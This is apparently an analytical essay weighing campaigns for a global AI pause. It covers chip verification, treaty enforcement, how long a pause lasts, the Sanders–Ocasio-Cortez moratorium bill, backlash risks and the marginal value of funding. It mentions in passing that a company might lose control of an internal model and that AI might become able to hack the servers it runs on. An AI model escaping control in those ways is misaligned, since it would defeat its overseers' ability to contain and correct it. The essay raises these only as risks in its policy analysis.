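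Finding hidden chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the treaty's ceiling in less than twelve days, and 100 could reach it in about four months. Inspectors would need sales records and informants to find clusters this small. The research group Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but located the facilities for only 15% of the total. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

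Inspectors could enter buildings and question staff, whereas Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only for large sites. A small hidden cluster would also be slow to do anything new. The 1,000 H100s that reach 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days would need more than three years for a run a hundred times larger. Better training methods would remove this protection, so a lasting pause probably depends on checking research as well as chips.

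*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could verify limits on research. For now, researchers need chips to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors would know where to look. But AI will probably take over much of the research, and a government could then run a secret programme with far fewer of the experts inspectors would want to interview. Amodei reports that AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic and is speeding up the company's work on its next models.

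### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft agreement therefore has members deny outsiders chips and chipmaking equipment, then impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member may sabotage, seize or bomb computing facilities, and the others promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

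In both cases strong states attacked a much weaker one. Similar threats might deter a middle-sized country from building superintelligence, especially one that could not make its own chips, but they would be far less credible against the United States or China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Under the draft, a country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and surrender its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A great power leaving to race would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues recognise the difficulty, noting that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. They suggest that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, but leave this out of the draft.

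### Making a pause last, and ending it

A pause may become harder to maintain even if everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because it gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas and would get less as the gap closed. The leader therefore has up to twelve months to discover cheating and respond. But both countries keep acquiring chips during a pause, and a cheater with more chips catches up faster. After two years, catching up would take only 5.7 months. As that time shrinks, the countries need closer monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the pause for one of them. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months.

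Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Gan applies the result to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. Even 31.8 months is little more than half of that period. The numbers are illustrative, though, and depend on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. Caps on chip production, which Scher and colleagues include in their plan, would slow this growth. But the model also leaves out the security risk of monitoring, which may matter more than the money. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to verify an agreement can threaten a country's security.

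Governments will also want to know how a pause would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that defined success and ended once the parties achieved it. Their exit terms mostly covered countries that wanted to leave early. A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but developers could spend the pause preparing to race again. An expert panel might judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict. If the pause were due to end after a period without AI accidents, anyone who wanted to prolong it could cause an accident.

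Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on computing power. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke wants members to have time to respond if an outsider starts catching up. The agreement would in effect pace AI development rather than pause it, because it would limit only computing power and AI would keep improving through better data and methods.

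Governments would probably find Finke's agreement easier to sign than MIRI's, but a government that wanted to resume racing might only have to block a deal for five years. MIRI's draft has no end date, and the United States and China must both agree to any major change. Either could therefore keep the restrictions in place after the other had decided that AI was safe.

### What low odds say about campaigning

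A global pause needs all four conditions, so it can be very unlikely for different reasons. In the invented cases below, each percentage is the chance that a condition holds if the earlier ones do. In the first two rows, a campaign raises the chance that governments want a pause by one percentage point. In the last row, it raises that chance by only a tenth of a point, because the governments are already nearly convinced.

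| Case | Governments want it | Verification works | Outsiders comply | It lasts | Chance of a pause | Campaign adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments are unwilling | 5% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 2.6% | 0.51 points |
| Verification is weak | 90% | 5% | 80% | 80% | 2.9% | 0.03 points |
| Everything is likely | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 81% | 0.09 points |

The first two people would both say a pause is unlikely, but the campaign adds sixteen times as much to the chance of one on the first person's figures as on the second's. That is also more than it adds in the last case, where a pause will probably happen anyway. The odds of a pause are therefore a poor guide to how much a campaign can add. Even the 0.51-point gain would fall short of the 0.65 points that a campaign needed to break even in the earlier worked example. A campaign that raised the chance of political will by 1.3 points would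 exceed that threshold.

Doubts about verification are a stronger reason not to campaign than doubts about political will, because protesters can't find hidden chips but may be able to change what governments want. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now, but that it lacks political will. If they are right, a campaign has a lot to gain. If Gan's less hopeful numbers are more accurate, even a successful campaign might win a pause that collapsed within two years. Verification also depends partly on political will, since governments that were more afraid of AI would probably pay for more inspectors and accept more intrusion.

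A sceptic can reply that campaigns don't create political will. Amodei offers some evidence for this when he writes that Anthropic pushed very hard for export controls and modest regulation, and that American policymakers largely rejected both because there was so much money to be made. This is more directly relevant to campaigning than his doubts about China, because it describes an actual attempt to change policy. But lobbying by one company is a poor test of what a public movement could do, and Amodei also thinks the public is much more worried about AI than policymakers are.

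Campaigners in the West would also have to influence Beijing, where they have little access. In Roussel and colleagues' model, whether they could do so indirectly depends on C, which measures how bad Chinese leaders think a catastrophe would be. When C is 1, China races whatever the United States does. When C is 5, China does best to copy the United States, so a believable American move towards a pause could lead China to do the same. Until the United States makes such a move, both countries may race in either case, so their racing does not show which case is real.

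## The objection that campaigning would produce backlash or the wrong kind of pause

Even if a campaign moves governments, it might win the wrong kind of pause, such as a halt in the United States alone, that leaves the world in more danger than no pause at all. Or it might fail and leave politicians less willing to listen to anyone who worries about AI. People have raised both fears since 2023, but they had little to cite until March 2026, when two members of Congress proposed halting construction of AI data centres.

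### The data-centre moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. It would immediately ban the construction and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed a law on AI that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the bill's text as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026), that law would have to ensure that AI is safe, that workers share in the gains, and that data centres do not raise electricity prices or damage communities or the environment.

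The bill would also ban the sale of American AI chips and other computing hardware to any country without similar protections, which currently includes China, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Sanders's office presented this as a way to stop a global race. So the sponsors did address what China would do while America waited, by proposing to deny it hardware rather than asking it to sign an agreement.

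The bill is some way short of a global pause. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, and the bill provides for no treaty or inspectors.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. It kept the export ban, but her office described the dangers differently in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In March the sponsors had wanted to protect privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity". In June "long-term economic and social stability" replaced "the future of humanity".

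### How the treaty could drop out

A week after the March announcement, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published *Press Play To Continue*, the most detailed case that a pause campaign would lead to the wrong kind of pause. He addresses people who care mainly, or even only, about catastrophic risk, and tries to persuade them to oppose a pause because of that concern.

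Leicht thinks the present state of AI is better than anyone had a right to hope. Developers discover new methods at about the time there are enough chips to use them, so AI improves only as fast as companies can build. Several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He compares a pause to reshuffling the deck when one likes one's hand, because it could break up this arrangement, and the industry that formed afterwards might have none of these advantages.

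David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher who wants the world to stop building advanced AI, replied in April 2026 in *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*. He called the card-game comparison silly, because the purpose of a pause is to gain time to improve the situation, not to draw again. He was also less positive than Leicht about the current situation. He argued that competition among several companies drives the race, and that democracies' lead hardly matters if the race probably ends in extinction whoever leads it.

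Leicht conceded that he had not developed the comparison well, and explained it in a reply to Krueger. He doubted that the companies and investors behind the current boom would survive a halt in anything like their present form. Everyone would still know that advanced AI was possible, so people would look for other ways to build it, perhaps choosing ones that a pause movement would not notice. Governments might build it before companies did. This is a good reason to worry about a halt that covers only data centres, but a weaker objection to MIRI's draft treaty, which would also restrict research.

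A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a pause would need support from moderates. Leicht thinks moderates distrust ideas that come from both ends of the political spectrum at once. Sanders is on the left, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator on the populist right, expressed sympathy with the bill's concerns. Leicht's example is caps on credit-card interest, which Sanders and Hawley both supported but which failed to advance. Krueger replied that these precedents come from a calmer time, and cited research by the polling firm Blue Rose in which AI was gaining importance among voters faster than any other issue.

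Leicht's main argument is about what happens if the coalition wins anyway. It would bring together people worried about jobs, electricity bills, the power of technology companies and extinction. Those worried about extinction have the smallest constituency and the weakest lobby, so when the coalition had to compromise, it would give up the demands that mattered mainly to that group. Leicht imagines campaigners getting their pause without an export ban, or limits on releasing models without limits on what companies do with them internally.

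The treaty would be especially easy to lose. Most of the coalition doesn't need one, because a domestic halt is enough to stop a data centre from raising the local electricity price. A treaty would also take far longer than a bill, and politicians would want something to show voters before the next presidential primaries. Leicht expects that once a domestic moratorium has majority support, politicians will pass it and promise to deal with the rest of the world later.

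He thinks the result would be worse than nothing. Chips, money and talented people would gradually move to other countries, and development would resume where American voters had no say over it. He considers the bill's export clause inadequate because it doesn't cover chips already abroad and supply chains move over time. Even a treaty could fail if one country stayed out and hosted AI companies.

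The bill's short history partly supports Leicht. A coalition held together by jobs and electricity prices might well lose interest in "the future of humanity", and the sponsors dropped that phrase from their description within three months. But the export ban, which Leicht had thought campaigners might have to give up, survived. Neither is strong evidence, because the wording changed in a press release, and a bill with ten supporters in a chamber of 435 has not reached the sort of bargaining that would test an export ban.

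### Who would stop a unilateral halt

Krueger doubts that a US-only pause would become law. He expects the national security establishment to oppose it strongly, and the president either to veto it or to negotiate an international pause instead. He also finds Leicht's scenario oddly specific, because it requires people worried about extinction to have enough influence to make a pause popular but too little to affect its contents.

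Leicht answered that Krueger's prediction was the more specific one, because it required security officials powerful enough to delay a popular bill for months or years while diplomats negotiated, but unable or unwilling to kill it. He added that a president would feel much the same pressure from voters as the 60 senators who had just given way. He also saw nothing strange about campaigners being able to popularise an idea but not control it, since joining a popular demand takes much less power than attaching a difficult international condition to it.

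Whether he is right about this last point depends on what a frightened public would want.

In *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, Krueger predicts that once people take the danger seriously, they will prefer stopping AI to regulating it, because stopping is simple and many people would distrust any system that gave governments power over AI. But a domestic ban on building data centres is simpler than a treaty and needs no international inspectors, so a public with these preferences might well choose the ban.

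Leicht weakens his case by agreeing with Krueger that a movement against AI will grow whether or not people worried about extinction join it. If anger about jobs and electricity would produce a moratorium anyway, pause campaigners can be blamed only for the little they add to its chances. They might even improve the bill by defending its export clause. Leicht doubts that they would have enough influence to matter, and says his main worry is the damage to their own cause.

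### Why a leader might not want to stop first

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, gave a different reason to fear a unilateral pause. In May 2025 comments on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, a post in favour of holding off, he wrote that the closer the race between countries, the less slack there is for alignment work. A country with a year's lead can use some of that time to make a dangerous system safer, but a week is too short. If America slows down without an agreement that holds others back, it uses up its lead early and has less left for a pause "when it counts".

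Roussel and colleagues' model of two racing states supports the same conclusion. In the model, a state whose rival is racing will pause at a much lower estimate of the harm from a catastrophe if it has a clear lead than if it has none. A leader that lets its rival catch up must therefore expect far more harm before it will pause again.

Shulman compares the problem to nuclear weapons. He favours international agreements to reduce arsenals, but would oppose NATO destroying all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs.

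Another commenter, Larks, described three ways a unilateral pause might not tighten the race. The other country might gain a large enough lead to have more slack than anyone before. It might feel less hurried and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman thought the first two were possible but less likely. He saw some truth in the third, but expected the gap to keep closing. Similarly, in Gan's model, the follower's dependence on the leader's ideas doubles the time it needs to catch up, but the lead still disappears.

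Larks also suggested imagining that China had credibly paused alone, and seeing how many of the benefits would apply to an American pause. But a pause by China, the follower, would immediately widen the American lead. If the United States paused instead, China would have to catch up before it could pull ahead, and the race would be tightest when the two were level.

Elmore disagrees with Shulman and thinks even a unilateral pause would make the world safer, because other countries would have no new American research to imitate. She also considers "Pause NOW" the clearest message. When a commenter proposed adding the condition that everyone stop at once, she answered that the pause should come first and the technical details afterwards, which is the order Leicht fears.

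Shulman has said his earlier criticism of pausing was aimed at the 2023 open letter, which in practice applied only to the leading American lab. He thinks campaigners should ask for the international agreement itself. He also warns them against intermediate goals that make a global deal only slightly more likely and do great damage if no deal follows.

### How many bad pauses a good one can outweigh

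Shulman's warning can be put as a ratio. In the earlier worked example, a good pause raises humanity's chance of survival by 20 percentage points and a second-best pause lowers it by 5. Let *g* be the chance of a good pause that a campaign adds and *b* the chance of a bad one. With side effects and forgone work set to zero, the campaign is worth:

> 20*g* − 5*b*

This is positive when *g* is more than a quarter of *b*, which means that more than 20% of the pauses the campaign adds are good. The campaign in the earlier example added one good pause for every two bad ones, well above that threshold, and came out negative only because of the work its members gave up.

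The required share depends on how harmful the bad pause would be:

| Survival lost in a bad pause | Good pauses needed | Share of added pauses that must be good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 for every 20 bad | 5% |
| 5 points | 1 for every 4 bad | 20% |
| 20 points | 1 for every 1 bad | 50% |
| 60 points | 3 for every 1 bad | 75% |

If a second-best pause would do some good, as Elmore believes, the campaign passes the test whatever the ratio of good pauses to second-best ones. Leicht thinks a second-best pause would do serious harm and is by far the most likely kind. If only one in twenty of the pauses the campaign added were good, the campaign would fail the test unless a bad pause did about one point of harm or less.

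The same arithmetic applies to the dispute about security officials. Suppose Congress is about to pass a domestic halt, with a 60% chance that it becomes law and remains unilateral, a 25% chance that the president blocks it and nothing follows, and a 15% chance that he negotiates a good global pause instead. The first outcome subtracts 3 points from the expected value, the second adds nothing and the third adds 3, so the total is zero. Krueger would give higher probabilities to the last two outcomes, and Leicht to the first.

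The moratorium bill may not deserve the full loss of 5 either. Leicht expects it to crash the AI market, but the post *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* predicts that a temporary ban on construction would hardly slow AI development. If that is right, the bill would reduce America's lead only slightly, and most of the danger in supporting it would be political.

### Global pauses that could still go wrong

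Even a pause that includes China could be the wrong kind. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, Leicht said a modest, coordinated slowdown could be good. But he thought a narrow pause on frontier development would be an "asymmetric treaty", because it would stop the one thing America does much better than China. China could use the pause to learn to make its own advanced chips, and the race would then restart without America's main advantage. To prevent that, inspectors would have to monitor Chinese industrial policy as well as training runs, which he considers extraordinarily difficult.

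Leicht also pointed out that people who dislike AI want to stop different things. If unemployment reached 10%, he expects voters would demand a halt to the use of AI at work, not to its development. Companies could then keep their best models to themselves and use them to build better ones. Leicht thinks the most frightening scenarios involve these internal models, because someone might steal one or the company might lose control of it, as in the Hugging Face incident. Even a popular, worldwide and strictly enforced ban on deployment could fail to reduce that danger.

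In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett argues that pushing for a pause without specifying its length could help produce a permanent one, which he thinks would probably do more harm than good. He contrasts moratoriums that ended quickly, such as biologists' 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms, with others that became indefinite legal bans. The Sanders bill would be at some risk of becoming an indefinite ban, since its moratorium would stay in force if Congress deadlocked.

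Leicht expects AI development to continue despite a pause, so that advanced AI arrives anyway under worse conditions, whereas Barnett fears that it might never arrive. Better forecasts could settle much of Leicht's disagreement with campaigners. Barnett's disagreement with them also depends on how someone weighs the benefits of advanced AI against the risk of extinction. If alignment proved unsolvable, PauseAI would consider a permanent halt, the outcome Barnett fears, a success.

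### How a campaign could discredit its allies

Second, a campaign could do harm even if it never leads to a pause. Leicht expects moderate politicians to want to look careful about AI without looking hostile to technology, and condemning a pause is an easy way to do that. He reports that within hours of the bill's announcement, moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked it, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* raises the related worry that the bill will tie AI safety to left-wing populism and weak environmental arguments, making more important rules harder to pass.

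Leicht wants governments to begin with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, then build a market of independent auditors, and finally use their findings to design narrow interventions. He fears that a fight over a pause would drag this work into presidential politics, where nobody would judge it on its merits. Krueger considers the plan clearly inadequate. He argues that audits are supposed to reveal whether a system is too dangerous, and that people who oppose a pause never explain what they would do if an audit found that one was.

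Even a small backlash could cancel the benefits of a campaign. Suppose milder rules would raise the chance of survival by 2 percentage points and have a 40% chance of passing. If a pause campaign lowers that chance to 35%, the expected loss is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 points, which equals the benefit from the extra chance of a good pause in the first worked example. If the campaign instead makes the milder rules look reasonable and raises their chance of passing to 45%, the campaign's benefit doubles.

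Social scientists have studied whether a movement's radical wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing, which they call the radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one on the animal rights movement and one on the climate movement. The presence of a radical group increased support for a moderate group in the same movement. The increase came from the radicals' tactics, such as destroying property, rather than their more extreme aims, because the tactics made the moderate group seem less radical by comparison.

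Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a group that wants to end new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. This is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would provide, because something else, such as following the news more closely, might have caused both changes.

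These results count against the idea that radicals always hurt their allies, but they are hard to apply to a pause campaign. PauseAI hands out flyers and holds small protests, so it is radical mainly in its demand. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, a radical demand did not help the moderates, so a lawful campaign for a pause might do little for milder proposals. The experiments also give no reason to recommend more destructive tactics, which could harm people. The researchers tested those tactics only for their effect on support for a moderate group.

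Leicht has two further reasons to doubt that the effect would help. He argues that it requires moderates who share the radicals' goals but propose gentler means, and in March 2026 he could find none in Congress. By the summer, such moderates were easier to find outside Congress, including the AI company employees who signed July's statement on a slowdown. Leicht also told ChinaTalk that many of the labs were warming to the idea. None of this shows that protesters helped to persuade them.

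His other reason is that a weaker version of a radical demand is not always an improvement. A climate activist who wants to end oil use can welcome almost any law that cuts emissions, but someone who wants a global pause may get a national one, or a law about jobs that ignores extinction. If Leicht is right about second-best pauses, a radical flank that made such pauses look moderate would do harm.

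Both studies also measured the opinions of ordinary people, while Leicht worries about legislators, who have donors and opponents to think about. The attacks on the moratorium bill are closer to what he predicts, but a senator can call a construction ban idiotic and still vote for safety reporting. Stronger evidence of a backlash would be legislators turning against milder rules they had supported and citing the demand for a pause as their reason.

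## The objections that it is too early and that the effort is better spent elsewhere

Someone can expect a campaign to win the right kind of pause without discrediting anyone and still decline to join it. They may think a pause would do more good in a few years, and not want to use up the public's willingness to stop AI before then. Or they may think their own time and money would do more good elsewhere.

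### Why a later pause might be worth more

Carl Shulman, who fears that a unilateral pause would waste America's lead, has also argued for waiting. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he explained why he had not signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. He expected progress to speed up enormously once AI can automate AI research, which is also when he thought AI might become able to hack the servers it runs on or undermine nuclear deterrence. At that stage, he said, having two years instead of two months for some safety work could make a huge difference. He also expected much more political momentum by then, because the evidence would be clearer.

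Suppose AI research eventually runs ten times as fast as it does today. A six-month pause at that point would hold back as much progress as a five-year pause would now. This comparison overstates the advantage of waiting, because a six-month pause gives people the same time to think whenever it happens. But during a later pause they would have much better AI to study, and perhaps to help them.

Shulman also worried that an early pause could use up the chance of a later one, especially if it were voluntary. In a voluntary pause, the companies most worried about extinction would stop, and the least worried would gain influence. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported.

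Elmore says Shulman later told her he had meant that unilateral pauses would be bad. Another participant in the same online discussion thought Shulman would still prefer a global pause later to one now. Both readings have some support, because his fear of losing influence to less careful developers applies only if some of them keep going during a pause, while his argument about when extra time is worth most applies to any pause.

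Much of the argument for saving a pause for later concerns a lead over rivals, which a company or country uses up by pausing alone. A global pause doesn't use up anyone's lead, because rivals stop too. One commenter in a later debate knew of nobody who thought an international pause was feasible but could last only a few months. The only thing a global pause might use up is the patience of voters and politicians.

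Some people who support a global pause in principle, including Karnofsky, have wanted it to start immediately. He wrote in *We're not ready* that he saw more than a 10% chance of AI transforming the world within a few years. He thought adequate protections could take years or even decades to develop.

### Agreeing now on when to stop

In the 2023 debate on pausing that Scott Alexander described, an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab proposed a way to wait without leaving the decision to the last minute. Regulators would test new models and require a pause when one crossed a set threshold of danger. For example, a developer might have to stop when its AI could do, with 80% reliability, 80% of the tasks needed to copy itself and survive without human help. The developer could continue only after showing that the danger would not arise.

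The researcher thought the best outcome might be a permanent halt, possibly with one closely monitored government project to build safe AI. They set this aside because they believed almost everyone considered it unrealistic.

The researcher gave several reasons for preferring a conditional pause to an immediate one. It would start when there were stronger models to study, and it might last longer because people would be more willing to stop after seeing clearer evidence of danger. It would also be easier to pass, since nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing and most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system. The researcher conceded that an immediate pause is easier to explain, harder to game and less likely to come too late, but thought regulators could make the risk of stopping too late tiny by setting a low threshold.

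David Manheim replied that politics moves too slowly for this. Even a bill passed the next day might not take effect for months or years. Talks on a nuclear treaty between two countries take years to begin and another three or four to finish. He had proposed a pause that would start in two years and last until there was a treaty. He was willing to make it conditional, because he expected AI to set off the remaining alarms within two years anyway.

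Manheim and the researcher therefore disagreed less than it first seemed, because both wanted governments to start work on a rule that would stop AI development later. Someone who thinks it is too early to pause can still campaign for a conditional pause, and the sooner they start, the more likely the rule is to be ready in time.

The researcher had other reasons to avoid a public campaign. They guessed that campaigners can get only about five words across to the public. That is too few to explain a conditional pause, so the public would probably demand an immediate one. They also feared that labs under public pressure would put their effort into looking safe. They preferred to persuade labs and officials directly.

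### The case for stopping as soon as possible

In mid-2026, Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, responded to the case for waiting. She argued that nobody can stop AI development at exactly the moment they choose, so it will grow more dangerous while governments try to halt it. She also thought that pausing now would make another pause more likely. Many people don't support a pause because they think it is impossible. One successful pause would show them otherwise and create the means to do it again. It would also show the public, which in her view dislikes AI but feels powerless, that institutions can shape technology. She also argued that if people wait until they are confident that current models are dangerous, they will start trying to pause very late. She claimed only that these points were at least as likely to be true as the assumptions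 behind waiting.

Her readers disagreed about how long it would take to stop AI development. Some pointed out that the US government had just restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggested that it could act fast. Those restrictions were a limited precedent, because they held back the release of models, not their development. One reader thought the government could get about 80% of the way to a domestic pause by telling the big labs to stop and working out the details later. Another expected a much slower process, in which campaigners would have to build support and work out how to track chips. Governments would then negotiate, fail and negotiate again before agreeing on a pause that would begin two years later.

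Another reader doubted that anyone could identify the last safe moment. Researchers would need to understand AI far better than they do now to know that the next model would be catastrophic when the current one was not. This problem affects any threshold based on tests of ability, but less so if the threshold is set well below the point of danger.

Shulman expects political momentum to grow as evidence of danger improves. But another writer, who agrees with Grace, argues that pausing will get harder as AI approaches human level, because AI will be worth so much by then. PauseAI's leaders add that governments are building AI into public services and defence, which will make it harder to confront the companies that supply it. If dependence on AI grows faster than fear of it, waiting will make a pause less likely.

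Shulman's argument also weakens with time. He wanted to save a pause for the period when AI automates AI research, and according to Amodei, AI was already doing some of that work at Anthropic in January 2026. One of Grace's readers worried that this process might already have its own momentum. If a treaty takes as long as Manheim thinks and that period is only a year or two away, people who want a pause then should already be asking for it.

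A more sympathetic reader agreed with most of Grace's points but did not think they justified a strong conclusion, partly because "pause now" could mean so many things. Another reader thought she was asking people who already had a particular pause in mind why they would postpone it. On that reading, her argument supports a treaty if a treaty is a good idea, but it can't justify a proposal that would be harmful at any time.

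### Whether willingness to pause runs out or grows

People who want to wait often assume that each pause uses up some of the willingness to pause. Grace treats that willingness more like a skill that improves with practice.

Her readers tested this against the Covid-19 pandemic. One suspected, while admitting it was a personal impression, that people had accepted strict measures in the abstract before 2020 but thought worse of them afterwards, and that opponents had since had years to organise. Others replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research. They also thought governments had learned useful lessons, such as how to develop and distribute vaccines quickly. The first commenter accepted that the science had improved, but maintained that doing something once makes it easier to repeat only if people think it worked, was fair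 and was worth it.

An early pause may struggle to meet that standard. If it prevents a disaster, critics can say there was never any danger. Another reader thought there was about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely. They worried that powerful interests would point out, probably correctly, that the early pause had done little to reduce immediate risk.

Even odds don't settle whether to pause early. An early pause is worth having when:

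> v₁ > (q₀ − q₁) × v₂

Here v₁ is the value of an early pause and v₂ the value of a later one. The chance of a later pause is q₀ if there is no early one and q₁ if there is. As an invented example, suppose an early pause would raise humanity's chance of survival by 2 percentage points and a later one would raise it by 20. Suppose also that the chance of a later pause is 40% without an early one.

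| Effect of an early pause | Chance of a later pause | Gain from the early pause | Expected gain from the later pause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early pause | 40% | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Willingness runs down sharply | 10% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Willingness runs down a little | 30% | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Willingness stays the same | 40% | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Willingness grows | 60% | 2 | 12 | 14 |

In this example, an early pause is worth having unless it lowers the chance of a later one by more than 10 percentage points. Someone who thinks an early pause is equally likely to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 60% can expect a gain of 9 points, slightly more than from waiting. If the rise were only to 45%, the expected gain would be 7.5 points, and they would do better to wait.

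However, the table compares pauses, and a campaign that starts today will not produce one immediately. Elmore argues that people have to start asking now to get a pause at any time. She sees no reliable way to time a demand. She also rejects the idea that society would get only one chance to pause, because she thinks a pause would become more popular as people became more familiar with it. The participant who had quoted Shulman to her agreed that it could make sense to build the field and draft legislation now, but thought that advocating an early pause might alienate people who would have supported a later one.

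The Covid comparison doesn't help much here, because people turned against lockdowns after living under them. A campaign that has not yet won imposes nothing on anyone, so it is less likely than an actual pause to exhaust the public's patience. But it does take up the attention of politicians, who can deal with only a few requests about AI at a time.

### The next hour and the next dollar

Shulman said an early pause would be "quite far down the list" of what he would ask policymakers for. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summed up the reasoning, and Shulman agreed. The public will support only so much burdensome action on AI, so people who fear extinction should choose policies that make AI much safer without greatly annoying people who don't share that fear. An early pause would annoy them a great deal and, in Shulman's view, add little safety. He would rather have intense alignment work and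 governments that can stop companies from cutting corners.

He also liked President Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to report on the training of powerful new models, because it left room for a pause later. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so even a modest request may not produce a lasting result.

People deciding where to put their effort need to compare what the next hour or dollar would add (its marginal value). An organisation's average results can be misleading. The nonprofit ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, had about one employee working on the US Congress for five months. In that time it briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices, according to ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). A commenter asked how successful the third,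 fourth and fifth employees would be at getting meetings, which a donor needs to know more than the average so far.

ControlAI's own forecast shows how marginal value can fall as funding grows. The group estimates that $50 million a year would give it about a 10% chance of winning a ban in the next few years, and that a budget of around $500 million would raise this to about 30%. The first $50 million would raise the chance by about 0.2 percentage points per million dollars, and the next $450 million by only about 0.04.

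Even the smaller figure could be good value if the forecast is right. Suppose a ban would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, like the good pause in the first worked example, and could not happen without ControlAI. A 10% chance of a ban would then be worth 2 points. If the same money could add half a point when spent on other safety work, the campaign would be the better choice as long as its real chance of success was above 2.5%.

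One commenter thought ControlAI was "enormously overestimating" its chances and asked for evidence that it could forecast well. ControlAI considers lack of awareness the main obstacle to a ban and says a single honest conversation is often enough to win someone over. A second commenter thought this work could backfire, pointing out that warnings about AI had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and feared that governments would also respond by racing. A defender of the plan replied that the companies' founders had carried on with their existing careers in business and research, whereas many people share decisions in a democracy, which should favour caution. If the second commenter is right, giving ControlAI more money could do harm even if it arranges meetings efficiently.

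### Who should campaign

Comparative advantage also matters, and it depends on how much other work each person would give up to campaign. Suppose a researcher could produce either 10 units of alignment research in a year or 4 units of campaigning, while an organiser could produce either 1 unit of research or 3 of campaigning. The researcher is better at both jobs, but if they campaign too, the result is 4 more units of campaigning and 10 fewer of research. That is worthwhile only if a unit of campaigning is worth more than 2.5 units of research.

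How much an alignment researcher gives up by campaigning depends partly on how likely the research is to succeed. Two people argued about this in 2026, after PauseAI US said that it "cautiously" supported some technical safety work. One thought this was far too lukewarm. They expected powerful AI to arrive unless there was an international agreement, so they wanted people to concentrate on alignment. The other supported many kinds of alignment research, but thought AI's abilities were so far ahead that researchers would probably not solve alignment in time, even with far more resources. A researcher who agrees with the second person gives up less by campaigning.

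The anonymous lab researcher thought the best alignment work happened inside AI companies. If so, the people doing it would give up more than most by leaving to campaign, and could lose the chance to persuade colleagues directly.

A policy adviser with access to officials faces a different choice. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a 2026 evaluation, describes a campaign by about three advisers who started with no contacts in the British Parliament in December 2024. Within sixteen months, 125 parliamentarians had signed a statement that recognised the risk of extinction from AI and called for binding regulation, or about 31 signatures per adviser per year. The campaign also led to two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government bill.

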